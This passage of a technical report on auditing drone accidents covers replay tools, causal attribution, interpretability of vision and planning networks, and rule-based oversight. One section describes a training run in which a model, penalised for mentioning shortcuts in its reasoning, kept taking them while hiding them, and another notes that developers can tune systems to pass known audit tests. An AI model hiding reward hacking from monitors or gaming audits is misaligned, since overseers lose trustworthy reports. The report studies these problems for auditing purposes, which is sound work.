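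FIRA doesn't rerun the flight with the original network, because that would require the camera images, which it leaves on the drone to save bandwidth. It can show that a corrupted network could have caused the crash, but it can't rule out another cause, such as a motor failing at the same moment.

### Choosing between the three tools

| | MAYDAY | RVPlayer | FIRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence needed | Source code, flight log and program log | Flight log with stored disturbances, a model of the drone, the crash position | Firmware, the network before take-off, data received by radio |
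| Works if the drone is lost | No | No | Yes |
| Faults covered | Bugs in control logic | Altered settings, false sensor readings, faulty safety thresholds | Image networks corrupted while learning in flight |
| Main blind spots | Hardware faults, false sensors, perception | Missed obstacles, hijacked control software | Unknown rate of false blame; networks that learn badly without an attack |
| Reruns the flight without the suspect | No | Yes | No |
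| Main test | 10 real bugs in simulated accidents | 48 drone and rover cases, 1,146 car cases | 48 simulated crashes |

An auditor with a recovered drone and its source code could use RVPlayer's replay to identify the setting that mattered and MAYDAY's program tracing to find the code that accepted it. But neither these tools nor FIRA covers the most common learned component on a working drone, a vision network that is trained on the ground and doesn't change in flight. If such a network missed a cart, MAYDAY and RVPlayer would not help explain why, and FIRA would have no updates to examine.

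### Several causes at once

An auditor who corrects only one factor per replay can miss every factor that caused a crash. For example, a drone might stop its motors when at least two of its three ground sensors indicate contact, and all three might do so falsely in mid-air. If a replay corrects only one sensor, the other two still stop the motors, so the auditor could wrongly conclude that none of the sensors caused the crash. The drone keeps flying only when a replay corrects at least two sensors at once.

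*AUDITA* (2026), a method for auditing groups of AI agents and robots, searches for the smallest set of actions that, if changed together, would have prevented the harm. If the set contains two actions, each gets a responsibility score of one half. These scores are a convention and don't determine who should pay. RVPlayer's search for the smallest effective change can also find such pairs, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Twenty possible causes form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

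*Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) addresses the amount of simulation needed to find a cause. Its method uses a third of its simulation runs to find which elements of the scenario have to change, then looks for a safe version by varying only those. The tests allowed 100 to 400 runs, similar to the number RVPlayer needed.

### How far to trust a simulated crash

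In RVPlayer's tests, the average position error of a faithful replay was less than 0.73 metres. That is accurate enough to investigate a drone that spins out of control in open air, but too imprecise for the drone that cut an internet cable in Waco. A few centimetres may decide whether a drone hits a cable.

In a faithful replay, RVPlayer limits the error by regularly moving the simulated drone back to its recorded position. In a what-if replay, the recorded positions can't be used to correct the error once a change sends the drone along a different path. The stored gusts may also be wrong for the new path, since they apply to the places where the real drone flew. A drone that turned ten metres earlier might have been sheltered by a building.

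Other traffic is even harder to replay. *ROCAS* (2024), which analyses crashes of self-driving cars, notes that drone tools mostly handle controllers and simple conditions such as wind. The wind's force can be stored as a number, but another vehicle might have moved differently if the car had. ROCAS therefore reruns the whole scenario in simulation many times, varying both the software and the physical surroundings. A drone audit needs the same approach when another aircraft is involved, as in the February 2025 test at Pendleton, where a second drone hovered above the MK30.

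One replay of each version isn't enough, because small differences can decide whether a drone crashes. Suppose an auditor replays each version 100 times with slightly varied winds, and the drone crashes 80 times with the suspect setting and 15 times without it. If removing the setting never causes a crash, it prevents 65 of the 80 crashes, so the chance that the setting was necessary for a given crash is 65 ÷ 80, or about 81%. That might persuade a court, but an engineer would also want to know what happened in the other 15 crashes.

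*Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems* (2025) accounts for chance by requiring that a cause make failure more likely than it would otherwise have been. In a simulation of an F-16 autopilot climbing from 1,000 to 1,400 feet, the method identified a state at 1,293 feet from which the aircraft was certain to exceed its G-force limit. An investigator can use this to see when the flight became unrecoverable, and therefore which earlier decisions to examine.

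Another weakness of all these tools is that researchers tested them mainly on faults they had planted or already understood, because scoring a diagnosis requires knowing the right answer. But a real crash may have a cause that isn't on the tool's list. RVPlayer labels all unexplained motion as an outside disturbance, so a cracked propeller could look like wind. An auditor can sometimes tell the two apart by the direction of the push. Wind keeps pushing in roughly the same compass direction when the drone turns, while a weak motor always makes the same corner of the aircraft sink.

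### Language models as log readers

Much of the newer work gives flight logs to a language model. This is attractive because few people can read a log well, and a model can suggest explanations in minutes. *Mission (Im)Possible* (2026) tests one such system on 50 logs from PX4 and ArduPilot, half of them from flights with a confirmed logic flaw:

| Method | Flawed flights found, out of 25 | False alarms, out of 25 |
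|---|---|---|
| Language model told which flaw to look for | 19 | 3 |
| Language model without that hint | 18 | 11 |
| Dronlomaly, an older anomaly detector | 4 | 15 |

The hint hardly helped the model find more flaws, but it removed most of the false alarms. An auditor should therefore ask a model to check a specific suspicion, such as whether the software registered a landing in mid-air, rather than ask it what went wrong. Even then, the test shows only that the model can recognise a flawed flight, not that it can explain an accident from scratch.

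Other evaluations are smaller or have no confirmed answers. *LLM-Agents Driven Automated Simulation Testing and Analysis of small Uncrewed Aerial Systems* (2025) used seven PX4 logs, each with one planted sensor failure. *DroPTC* finds and classifies the sentences in a flight log that indicate a problem, which speeds up reading but doesn't test what caused it.

*Introducing an AI-Assisted Log Diagnosis Engine*, a post on ArduPilot's forum, describes a tool that its developer ran on 34 crash logs posted by other users. In seven of the eight crashes that their owners had described as oscillation, the tool diagnosed a compass or motor problem. Oscillation is a symptom, so the tool may have found the underlying faults, but it may also tend to give those diagnoses regardless of the cause. Nobody had established the true causes. The developer asked experts to check the results, and one person in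 the thread called the output "garbage".

A more basic difficulty is that reports and logs tend to record what happened next, which can lead a reader to identify what an input changed rather than whether the decision depended on it. *TempoBench* (2025) gives an example with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which stronger models have since superseded. When asked which inputs a system's output had depended on at each of eight steps, the model was right on three. On the other five, it named inputs that had changed the system's internal state but not its output. The equivalent mistake on a drone would be to blame a turn on a new camera reading because it updated the obstacle map, even though the drone would have turned the same way without it.

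Some developers deliberately do without replay. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) describes a team of AI agents that diagnoses faults in autonomous heavy vehicles from the recording of the incident alone, because reconstructing the scenario takes too much work. The agents produce a ranked list of possible causes. This may be enough for an engineer deciding where to look first, but an auditor who has to name a cause would still want to replay the incident without the top-ranked one and see whether the accident still happens.

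That test can also be done with a real flight. *GSoC 2026*, a project to improve ArduPilot's log analysis, adds a language model to conventional checks. If the checks find a bad setting, the system proposes a correction for the user to approve and recommends a short flight to compare the new log with the old one. A real flight avoids simulator error, but the weather won't be the same. If the original crash required a strong gust, a smooth flight in calm weather proves very little about the setting.

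## Explaining what a neural network contributed

Program tracing and replay can show an auditor that a vision network missed an obstacle or that a learned planner chose a strange manoeuvre, but not why. Nobody can read the reason from a network's weights, so the auditor has to experiment on the network.

### Repeating the decision

The auditor should start by running the network again and checking that its output matches the log. For this, the operator needs to have kept:

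- the exact input, as the camera or lidar delivered it, including earlier frames if the network combines several
- the weights, in the compressed form that flew
- the preprocessing code, which crops, shrinks and recolours each image before it reaches the network
- the random seed, or the random numbers themselves, if the network uses any

Preprocessing can matter as much as the weights. If the software shrinks each image from 1,920 pixels wide to 640, a cable three pixels thick becomes one pixel thick before the network receives the image. Detectors rarely use random numbers in flight, but some newer networks start from random noise and refine it into a movement. The same image can then produce a different manoeuvre each time.

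If the log shows a confidence of 0.42 but the rerun produces 0.47, something in the setup differs. The auditor has to find the difference before trying to explain the output, or the explanation will describe a different network from the one that flew the drone.

### A missed cable

This case and its numbers are invented. A delivery drone flying at 12 metres a second hits a cable. In a frame saved 20 metres before the collision, with the sun low behind the cable, the detector gave "cable" a confidence of 0.42. The planner ignores anything below 0.50. Rerunning the detector on the saved frame also gives 0.42, so the auditor changes one thing at a time.

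| Change | Confidence | What the auditor can say | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the glare | 0.61 | The detector accepts the cable in the edited image | Whether the editing changed anything besides the glare |
| Use the frame from 10 metres, with glare | 0.55 | The detector could find this cable in glare, but too late for the drone to stop | Whether the drone could have swerved |
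| Lower the threshold to 0.40 | 0.42 | The planner would have received the detection at 20 metres | Whether the drone would have avoided the cable, and how many false alarms the new threshold would cause |

Each row is a counterfactual. TRACE would log them when the decision is made, whereas the auditor gets them by rerunning the network. They cover only the detector's output, so the auditor has to replay the whole flight to find out whether the drone would have avoided the cable.

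The glare result is the easiest to overstate. Editing software can't recover what the sun hid, so it fills in plausible pixels and may draw the cable more sharply than any camera would have recorded it. The auditor could check by photographing the same cable at the same time of day, with and without something shading the lens. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) tests driving models on scenes edited with an image generator. In one example, a fallen tree blocks a lane. If the tree is why the car changes lanes, the car should drive straight on when someone removes the tree from the picture.

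A drone flying at 12 metres per second and slowing by 6 metres per second squared needs 12 metres to stop (12² ÷ (2 × 6)). The miss at 20 metres therefore mattered, because a detection at 10 metres comes too late even if the software reacts instantly. The two frames may also differ in angle and background, so the auditor can't attribute the whole rise from 0.42 to 0.55 to distance.

Lowering the threshold doesn't change the network, and the result doesn't show that 0.40 is a better setting. A confidence of 0.42 doesn't necessarily mean there is a 42% chance that the cable is real. Suppose the maker checks 1,000 archived detections that scored between 0.40 and 0.50. If 700 were real obstacles, the higher threshold was discarding many correct warnings. If only 20 were real, the lower threshold would have sent the planner 980 false warnings.

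Both the glare and the threshold caused the miss at 20 metres under the working definition of a cause, since changing either one would have put the cable on the planner's map. If an auditor reported only one of them, the miss would look like just bad luck with the glare or just a bad threshold setting.

### Dividing the effect between inputs

Feature attribution gives each input a number that measures its contribution to the output. The best-known version uses the Shapley value, which game theorists devised to divide a team's winnings fairly. An input's Shapley value is its average contribution over every order in which the inputs could be added.

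To calculate the contributions of glare and distance, the auditor also needs the detector's score for the cable from 10 metres without glare, which is 0.90. Together, glare and the extra distance lower the score to 0.42, a loss of 0.48. If the auditor adds glare first, the score falls from 0.90 to 0.55, and the extra distance then lowers it to 0.42. If the auditor adds the distance first, the score falls to 0.61, and glare then lowers it to 0.42.

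| Order | Loss from glare | Loss from distance |
|---|---|---|
| Glare first | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| Distance first | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.27 | 0.21 |

The two values add up to 0.48, so they account for the whole loss. Without glare, the score was 0.61, not the 0.69 a reader might expect from adding glare's 0.27 to the original 0.42.

The values also depend on the reference case. Suppose the auditor compares the flight with a view from 15 metres, where the detector gives 0.70 without glare and 0.50 with it. Glare's value is then 0.195 out of a total loss of 0.28, so its share rises from 56% to 70%, although the network and the crash are the same. A maker that wanted to blame glare could choose the second reference, so auditors should report which one they used and why.

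With more inputs, the calculation soon becomes impossible to do exactly, since 20 inputs already have more than a million combinations. A family of methods called SHAP approximates it. *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection based on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies one of these methods to a drone's guidance network that takes depth images as input. It cites SHAP's mathematical guarantees as the reason for choosing it over LIME, an alternative. Those guarantees cover how the method divides the credit once someone has chosen a reference, but not whether the reference is sensible or the approximation is close.

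*Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for UAV Autonomous Navigation* (2020) ranks the inputs to a drone's navigation network by their average SHAP value for each flight command, and plots the values for 2,858 samples from 20 flight paths. These averages can show a developer what the network usually relies on, but an auditor needs the values for the one command in question, because that command may be unusual. The paper calls feature attribution "still pretty shallow".

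### Heat maps of influential pixels

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most influenced the network's output. One method covers each patch of the image in turn and records how much the output changes. A faster method calculates how much the output would change if each pixel changed very slightly. Other methods use activations, the numbers that one layer of the network passes to the next. The 2020 navigation study combines a map of this kind with SHAP values and adds a written explanation for non-experts.

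If a drone missed a cable, the auditor has to request a map for the network's "cable" score at the place where the cable was. A map for something the network did detect, such as the trees behind the cable, only explains why it detected the trees.

A sensitivity map shows which parts of an image the network's score was sensitive to, but often not whether they raised or lowered it. If the map is brightest over glare, the glare may have lowered the score for a cable by washing the cable out, or raised it because the network treated a bright streak as part of a cable. These problems need different repairs, but a map without signs can't distinguish them. Maps based on tiny changes to the image can also miss an influence that appears only when a large area changes at once.

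### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

A heat map over the glare looks convincing because it matches what a person would expect. That match isn't evidence of the map's faithfulness, which is how accurately it shows what produced the output. Two tests can expose an unfaithful map.

In the first test, the auditor removes the supposedly decisive input. Suppose the auditor covers the map's highlighted area with plain sky and the score rises from 0.42 to 0.58. Covering 100 other patches of the same size changes the score by 0.03 on average and never by more than 0.07. The highlighted area therefore had an unusually large influence, and it lowered the score. If covering it had changed the score by only 0.02, the map would have failed the test.

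The replacement can itself change the score, because a flat patch of colour is unlike anything in the training images. The auditor should repeat the test with blurred pixels and with sky from another photograph. If only one replacement raises the score, that replacement probably caused the rise. The test can also wrongly reject a good map when either of two clues is enough. If the network could recognise a cable from either the wire or its pole, covering one might not change the score.

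The second test is to replace the network's trained weights with random numbers and make the map again. The randomised network can't recognise anything, so its map should look different. If the glare still stands out just as clearly, the map probably reflects bright areas and edges in the photograph rather than what the network has learned. Randomising one layer at a time, starting nearest the output, is useful because the map may depend on some layers but not others.

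A map that passes both tests could still be incomplete, so a failure is more informative than a pass.

### Simpler models that imitate the network

A surrogate is a simple model that an engineer trains to copy a network's outputs. It might be a decision tree with a rule such as "if the cable is under two pixels thick and the sun is within 20 degrees, report nothing". Anyone can understand that rule and use it to choose which flights to check for similar misses.

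An accurate account of how the tree decides may still be a wrong account of how the network does. Engineers measure the match by how often the two agree, but a high average can hide poor agreement on the cases that matter. Suppose the tree agrees with the network on 9,700 of 10,000 images but disagrees on 60 of the 100 images that contain cables. It then matches the network 97% of the time overall and only 40% of the time on images with cables. An auditor should therefore ask for the agreement rate on cases like the one under investigation.

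LIME builds a local surrogate, a model that imitates the network only for small variations on one input. This suits an audit of a single decision better than a global surrogate does, but the result depends on which variations the engineer generates. If the engineer only blanks out squares of the image, for example, the surrogate can't show whether distance affected the decision.

### Experimenting on internal activations

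The methods described so far change a network's inputs and observe its outputs. Researchers can also read or change the activations in between. Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 concerns vision-language-action models, which are networks that turn images and instructions into movements. The experiments below used robot arms, mostly in simulation, so they are better evidence about the methods than about drones.

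A probe is a small model that predicts a particular fact from the activations. It can show that the activations contain information about the cable, but not whether the network used or ignored that information. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026), probes identified the type of instruction from the activations with over 99% accuracy, yet the instruction often made no apparent difference to what the robots did. When a model called π0.5 was told not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 trials.

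The instruction mattered more when the scene left the goal unclear. On tasks where the objects made the goal fairly obvious, π0.5 succeeded 91.0% of the time with the correct instruction and 31.6% with none. On more ambiguous tasks, removing the instruction cut its success rate from 92.6% to 5.8%. An audit of a drone that takes spoken instructions should test the network in the situation under dispute, because the same network may rely on the words in one situation and on the camera in another.

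Changing the activations gives stronger evidence than reading them. Grant and colleagues recorded π0.5's activations during one task, then copied them into the network while it was doing another. This made a real robot arm perform the recorded task in 26 of 26 trials when they copied in one direction between the two tasks, and in 18 of 26 in the other. The arm did so in none of 49 trials without copying, and in one of 48 when they inserted random numbers of the same overall size instead. The random control is essential because almost any large disturbance inside a network will change what a robot does.

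They then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from where it had been during the recording. With the copied activations, the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials. Grant and colleagues conclude that the network stores movements tied to fixed coordinates, which would explain why such robots fail when someone moves an object slightly. The experiment shows that those layers carry a location. It is weaker evidence that the robot ignores its camera in normal use, because the arm went to the object's new position when the activations were not copied.

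The strength of the effect also depends on the model and the measure. In simulation, the copied movement dominated 99.6% of the time for π0.5 but 57.0% for GR00T N1.5, and the GR00T figure dropped to 6.7% when the comparison used the gripper's speed instead of the commands. An auditor who reported one of these numbers without explaining how it was measured could badly mislead a court.

Some methods break the activations down into features that a person can name. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, found directions inside two models that corresponded to ideas such as speed, and changed a real robot arm's behaviour by adjusting them. An auditor learns less from removing a feature if nothing changes, because other features may carry the same information. This is probably why removing a single feature in Grant and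 colleagues' tests had no effect in between 28% and 92% of combinations of concept and task, depending on the model.

For the cable, an engineer could store the activations from the image without glare and copy small groups of them into the run with glare. If one group raises the score from 0.42 to above 0.50, glare probably did much of its damage through that group. This requires a new run for every group, which is slow in a large network. A shortcut called attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

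estimated effect = (stored activation − current activation) × slope of the output

The slope is how fast the output changes when the activation changes slightly. The estimate is accurate if the output changes at a steady rate. If the output stays flat and jumps only once the activation passes some level, the slope in the flat part is zero and the estimate misses the jump.

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), Wulff and Cangelosi altered instructions, for example by changing "left" to "right", and compared the shortcut with real copying in two models. For GR00T N1.7, the two sets of results correlated at 0.946, close to perfect agreement. For π0.5, the correlation was 0.089, hardly better than chance. When they reversed directions in π0.5's instructions, the shortcut got the sign wrong in several layers. An auditor can use the shortcut to decide where to look,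 but has to confirm the result by real copying on the network that flew.

### Written reasoning as evidence

When a language model plans a drone's actions, its decisions seem easier to explain because the model can write out its reasoning before it gives a plan. That text can affect what a robot does. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) tested a simulated robot that writes its reasoning in plain text before it moves. The researchers gave the robot an instruction that named the wrong objects, then replaced its reasoning with what it writes for the correct instruction. This recovered 47.8 percentage points of the success rate lost to the wrong instruction.

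But reasoning that influences an action can still omit other things that influenced it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally penalised a model for shortcuts that appeared in its written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way to score well without properly doing the task. The run was small and not part of any production model, according to a passage from the full safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Words about shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

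Anyone who had read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. Google gives the case as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The model wasn't flying a drone, and other training might have a smaller effect. Still, even before the penalty had taken full effect, the reasoning left out about one shortcut in nine. An auditor has a good lead if a planner writes that it cut across a schoolyard to save battery, but can't rule the battery out just because the planner doesn't mention it. The auditor should also ask the maker whether the reasoning affected the planner's score in training.

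Consistency between a model's reasoning and its action doesn't prove that the reasoning produced the action. Foutter and colleagues define reasoning as faithful in the strict sense if the action depends on it, so that changing "keep lane" to "turn right" in the text makes the car turn right. They point out that a model could write perfectly consistent reasoning and compute the action another way. They compared a model on 200 driving scenes before and after further training that rewarded better driving. The later version often predicted a better path even when its reasoning was no better, or was worse.

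They then trained a model with a reward for consistent reasoning, which improved its consistency by 4% and 18% over two other training methods. Google's experience is a reason to be wary of these gains, because a model trained this way may learn to write better explanations without changing how it chooses. A better sign is that the model responded 1.6 times as well as a leading model to edited scenes, such as one with an added obstacle, because better wording alone can't produce that result.

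The drone may also fail to follow its stated reasoning. *Do What You Say* (2025) describes this failure in robots that write a plan before they move. An auditor can detect it from the mission log, without examining the network.

To test a stated reason, the auditor has to change the facts given to the planner. Suppose the planner's output gives people to the south as the reason for taking a northern route. The auditor deletes the people from the planner's list of objects and runs the planner 20 times, since its answers vary. If the route still goes north every time, the people were not the deciding factor. The auditor then restores them and shuffles the list. If the route changes and the order of the list is not mentioned in the planner's reasoning, something missing from the written explanation is affecting the choice.

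### Explanations for the person supervising the flight

An explanation that helps a supervisor during a flight may give an auditor only a starting point afterwards. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) discusses a case in which an empty self-driving car hits a girl and there are no witnesses. An explanation of what the car observed and which rules it acted on would give investigators clues, which they would still have to check.

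Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, studied what supervisors can take in. They made 90-second videos of simulated search missions in which drones explained changes in their behaviour, such as flying lower because of mist. In some videos a drone made an error, such as following an object it had mistaken for a person. The researchers analysed answers from 78 online workers, who each watched one video, and from seven people with drone experience, who watched all five.

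| Video | Questions about the mission that online workers answered correctly | Median workload score |
|---|---|---|
| One drone acts, wrongly | 23% | 66 |
| One drone acts, correctly | 62.5% | 72.5 |
| Two act, one wrongly, short explanations | 39.5% | 86 |
| Two act, one wrongly, detailed explanations | 32% | 84.5 |
| Two act, both correctly | 49% | 74 |

When two drones acted at once and one was wrong, 64% of viewers understood both actions with short explanations and 48% with detailed ones. With roughly 16 people per video, that difference is two or three people, so it is weak evidence on its own. But the viewers' most common complaint, that things happened too fast, supports it.

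The results for the first video are more worrying. Most viewers, 87.5%, understood that the drone was trying to follow someone, but few realised that nobody was there. Five of the seven experienced people also believed there was someone to follow. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations worsened automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine reports. Their study can't establish that, because nobody watched a version without explanations. It does show that an explanation didn't stop people from believing a false detection.

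The study recommends giving a supervisor about four pieces of information, putting the most serious events first, and including something to check, such as the video frame behind a detection. An auditor has days instead of seconds, and needs the full decision record and the means to rerun the decision. The study's interface gave details only when the drone's confidence was low. That reduces clutter in flight, but audits often have to explain mistakes made with high confidence, so the drone should log the full details whether or not it displays them.

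### Using a readable model from the start

All the difficulties above come from explaining a model after someone has built it. An interpretable model, such as a short decision tree or a hand-written rule, avoids most of them because the auditor can read the reason for a decision from the model itself. If the rule contains a bad threshold, an engineer can change that number and predict the effect, whereas retraining a network to fix one fault may introduce another. Häon and colleagues acknowledge that methods for interpreting vision-language-action models fall far short of conventional robotics, where engineers write down the equations for movement and control.

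The main argument against interpretable models is that drones using them may fly worse. A small colour image of 640 by 480 pixels contains 921,600 numbers, and nobody has a short rule that reliably finds a cable in them. A rule that looks for "a thin dark line against the sky" would miss a cable in front of trees and mistake the edge of a roof for a cable. A decision tree with thousands of branches might do better but would be no easier to read than a network. Suppose a readable detector misses 60 cables in 1,000 and a network misses 20. Choosing the readable detector means accepting 40 more misses to understand them all, and people under the flight path might reasonably prefer fewer crashes.

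Supporters of interpretable models can reply that the gap is sometimes small or absent, and that engineers can close it faster when they can see what went wrong. They can also object that the figure of 20 comes from test images, which may not include the conditions that cause a drone to crash. Which side is right depends largely on the task, and a maker can measure the gap by running both kinds of model on the same difficult cases.

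A readable rule may well be good enough for choosing a landing spot from a few measurements, such as slope, distance to people and remaining battery, and a maker that prefers a network should have to show what the network improves. The case for a network is much stronger for recognising objects in images. The usual combination of a learned detector and a hand-written planner limits the hard part of the audit to perception. The maker can also add a simple rule that makes the drone brake whenever the lidar measures anything within stopping distance, whatever the network detects. Such a rule is easy to audit, although a thin cable may reflect too little laser light to trigger it.

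## Judging the decision and reporting who must answer for it

Once an auditor knows what a drone did and as much as the evidence allows about why, they have to decide whether the action was acceptable. Two honest reviewers could apply a standard such as "keep a safe distance" to the same log and disagree about whether it was.

### Turning a standard into a rule

Part of the difficulty, according to Rahwan's *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017), is that lawyers and ethicists are good at spotting how a system might violate a principle but don't always express the principle in a form that engineers can build or test. To make "keep a safe distance" testable, somebody has to choose the distance and decide how long a breach may last. For example, an operator might require its drones to stay at least 10 metres from obstacles and to recover within 2 seconds of any breach.

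Signal temporal logic (STL) is a notation for rules about quantities that change over time. In STL, G means "always" and F means "at some point", each within a stated interval. If d is the distance to the nearest obstacle in metres, the two parts of the rule for a 10-second log are

G[0,10] (d ≥ 10)

G[0,10] (d < 10 → F[0,2] (d ≥ 10))

The first formula means that d is at least 10 throughout the log. The second means that whenever d is below 10, it gets back to 10 or more within the next 2 seconds. This invented log has one reading a second:

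| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (m) | 15 | 12 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 12 | 14 | 15 |
| Distance − 10 | 5 | 2 | −2 | 1 | 3 | −1 | −4 | −3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

The score for the first part is the lowest number in the bottom row, −4 metres. The minus sign means the drone broke the rule, and the 4 means it went 4 metres inside the limit. The score for the second part is 2 seconds minus the recovery time. The first breach lasts from 2 to 3 seconds, which gives 2 − 1 = +1. The second lasts from 5 to 8 seconds, which gives 2 − 3 = −1, so the drone recovered one second too late.

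That verdict depends on the accuracy of the distance sensor. If readings can be wrong by a metre, the 9 metres recorded at 5 seconds might have been 10. The breach would then run from 6 to 8 seconds, and the drone would just have met the limit.

A drone could also satisfy the second part by moving clear for an instant and coming back. *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2022) therefore adds a score for how long the drone stays clear. If the operator requires 3 seconds, the first recovery in the table is 1 second too short, because the drone is too close again after 2 seconds. The log ends 2 seconds after the second recovery, so nobody can tell whether that one lasted the required 3 seconds.

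A reader needs the formula to understand a score. Chen and colleagues tested their scores on a simulated delivery drone that wobbled while carrying a package. It had to stay 1.5 metres from buildings and recover from any breach within 4 seconds. Its slowest recovery was 0.25 seconds late. When they moved "always" to a different place in the formula, the same flight came out 73.3 seconds late, because the score then measured the time from take-off until the last breach was over. The drone also never exceeded its height limit, yet one version of the height rule gave it a negative score for the final moment because the log contained nothing after that.

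Engineers have used rules of this kind on real drones for years. *Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS* (2018) describes how a team wrote rules for the German Aerospace Center's research drones by interviewing the engineers responsible for each component, then checked the rules on known test flights. *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (2024) also draws rules from official aviation standards. Testing a rule on flights that engineers already understand exposes mistakes in how it was written, but it can't show that 10 metres was the right distance. People who live under the route might want 20, and engineers have no special authority to decide that.

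Some software can change the rules as it plans. *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) describes a system that translates plain-language instructions into STL and can relax some of the mission's goals if no path satisfies them all. The drone's log has to show which goals the software relaxed, or the auditor will check the flight against rules that no longer applied.

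### The Glass Box

*Integrating Comprehensive Human Oversight in Drone Deployment* (Verdiesen, Aler Tubella and Dignum, 2021) extends rule checking from the aircraft to the people who plan and launch it. Its Glass Box framework is for drones that have no contact with anyone during flight, so all checks take place before take-off or after landing.

In the interpretation stage, the people involved in a deployment turn a broad value, such as lawfulness, into norms that require or forbid particular actions. They then turn each norm into observable requirements. Meeting a requirement "counts as" meeting the norm above it only in that context, so a new area or purpose needs new norms. In the observation stage, staff or software check every requirement. The people responsible for violations must explain them in a review, and the results help set the norms for the next deployment.

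The worked case is an unarmed military surveillance drone that must stay inside its area of operations, keep out of a restricted zone, and avoid an area where an enemy could jam it. Before the flight, staff confirm that the weather is suitable and that they have a map and the boundaries of all three areas. They must get anything that is missing before going on. Staff request a drone only after someone approves the mission. When the drone returns, they compare its path with the boundaries and the plan, and list any violations in a debrief report. If the drone followed its planned path but crossed the restricted zone because nobody had supplied the boundary, the report would show a human failure.

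Verdiesen and colleagues treat the drone as a closed box for three reasons: makers often keep their software secret, the people who have to act on the results may not have the training to check a drone's internal logic, and a method that ignores that logic works with any kind of AI.

They call their case a toy example. They took its norms from existing Dutch military practice, so they haven't yet tested the step from values to norms, which is probably the hardest. The check on the flight path is also weak because there is no contact with the drone during the flight. The path presumably comes from the drone's own records, so staff are relying on data from the closed box itself.

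There is a strong case for examining a drone's internal workings when something has gone wrong. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as being able to choose a system's inputs and observe its outputs. The Glass Box offers less than that, because staff see only the situations that arise in real missions. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit almost always requires at least the ability to choose inputs, which it compares to crash-testing a car. An auditor who also has the trained weights can inspect every part of the car.

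Casper and colleagues object that nobody can test more than a tiny share of the possible inputs, and that a developer who knows the tests can tune the system to pass them. They add that an auditor outside the system can't study its components separately. Most of their evidence concerns general AI systems, but the last objection applies directly to drones, because a path through a restricted zone looks the same from outside whether the map, the position estimate or the planner was wrong.

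Casper and colleagues describe ways for auditors to run any analysis on a model without being able to copy it, for instance through a remote interface or in a secure room, backed by legal duties of confidentiality. These methods weaken secrecy as a reason for keeping the box closed. A better reason is that most people lack the technical training to look inside. They have to trust a specialist's explanation of the results, whereas anyone can compare a flight path on a map with a boundary. A sensible operator would run closed-box checks on every flight and open the system after a serious or unexplained failure.

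### What the drone could have known

A bad outcome makes a decision look worse than it was. Suppose a failing drone has to choose between two landing spots. Based on its camera and lidar data, the chance that someone is nearby is 1 in 1,000 at spot A and 1 in 20 at spot B. The drone picks A, and a child runs out from behind a hedge and gets hurt. A was still the right choice given the evidence. If the drone had picked B and hurt no one, it would have taken 50 times the risk, and probably nobody would have opened an audit.

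"Could have known" covers data the drone could have gathered as well as data its software already had. If three more seconds of hovering would have revealed the child, and the battery allowed it, her presence counts as something the drone could have known. The auditor then has to judge whether the drone's rules should have made it wait.

Sometimes an audit should judge an earlier decision made by people. In December 2024, faulty sensor data led the two MK30s to register a landing in mid-air, and they stopped their motors, which is the normal response to a landing. It would be more useful to judge whether Amazon's engineers should have approved letting that sensor data stop the motors, given what they could have known at the time.

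Auditors can limit hindsight bias by giving reviewers the record only up to the moment of the decision, mixed with similar records from flights that ended well. If these reviewers call the decision sound and others who know that the flight injured someone call it reckless, hindsight probably explains the difference.

### One decision or a pattern

A fleet can behave unacceptably even if each decision seems defensible. Suppose an operator claims that its drones break the 10-metre rule on no more than 1 landing in 1,000, and an auditor finds 8 breaches in 4,000 landings. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, an average of 4 would be expected, but there is still about a 5% chance of 8 or more. The total is therefore only weak evidence against the claim.

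The locations could be much stronger evidence. If 6 of the 8 breaches happened in a neighbourhood that gets a tenth of the landings, the probability of so many there by chance is about 1 in 43,000. If the auditor checked ten neighbourhoods before noticing this one, the probability rises to roughly 1 in 4,300. But the gardens there may simply be small, and each drone may have picked the best spot available. In that case, the auditor should question the operator's decision to deliver to those gardens at all.

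An auditor should choose the statistical test before looking at the results. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* describes a New York City law on hiring software that requires audits to use enough data to be "statistically significant" but doesn't specify how to determine significance. Auditors who make different assumptions can reach opposite conclusions.

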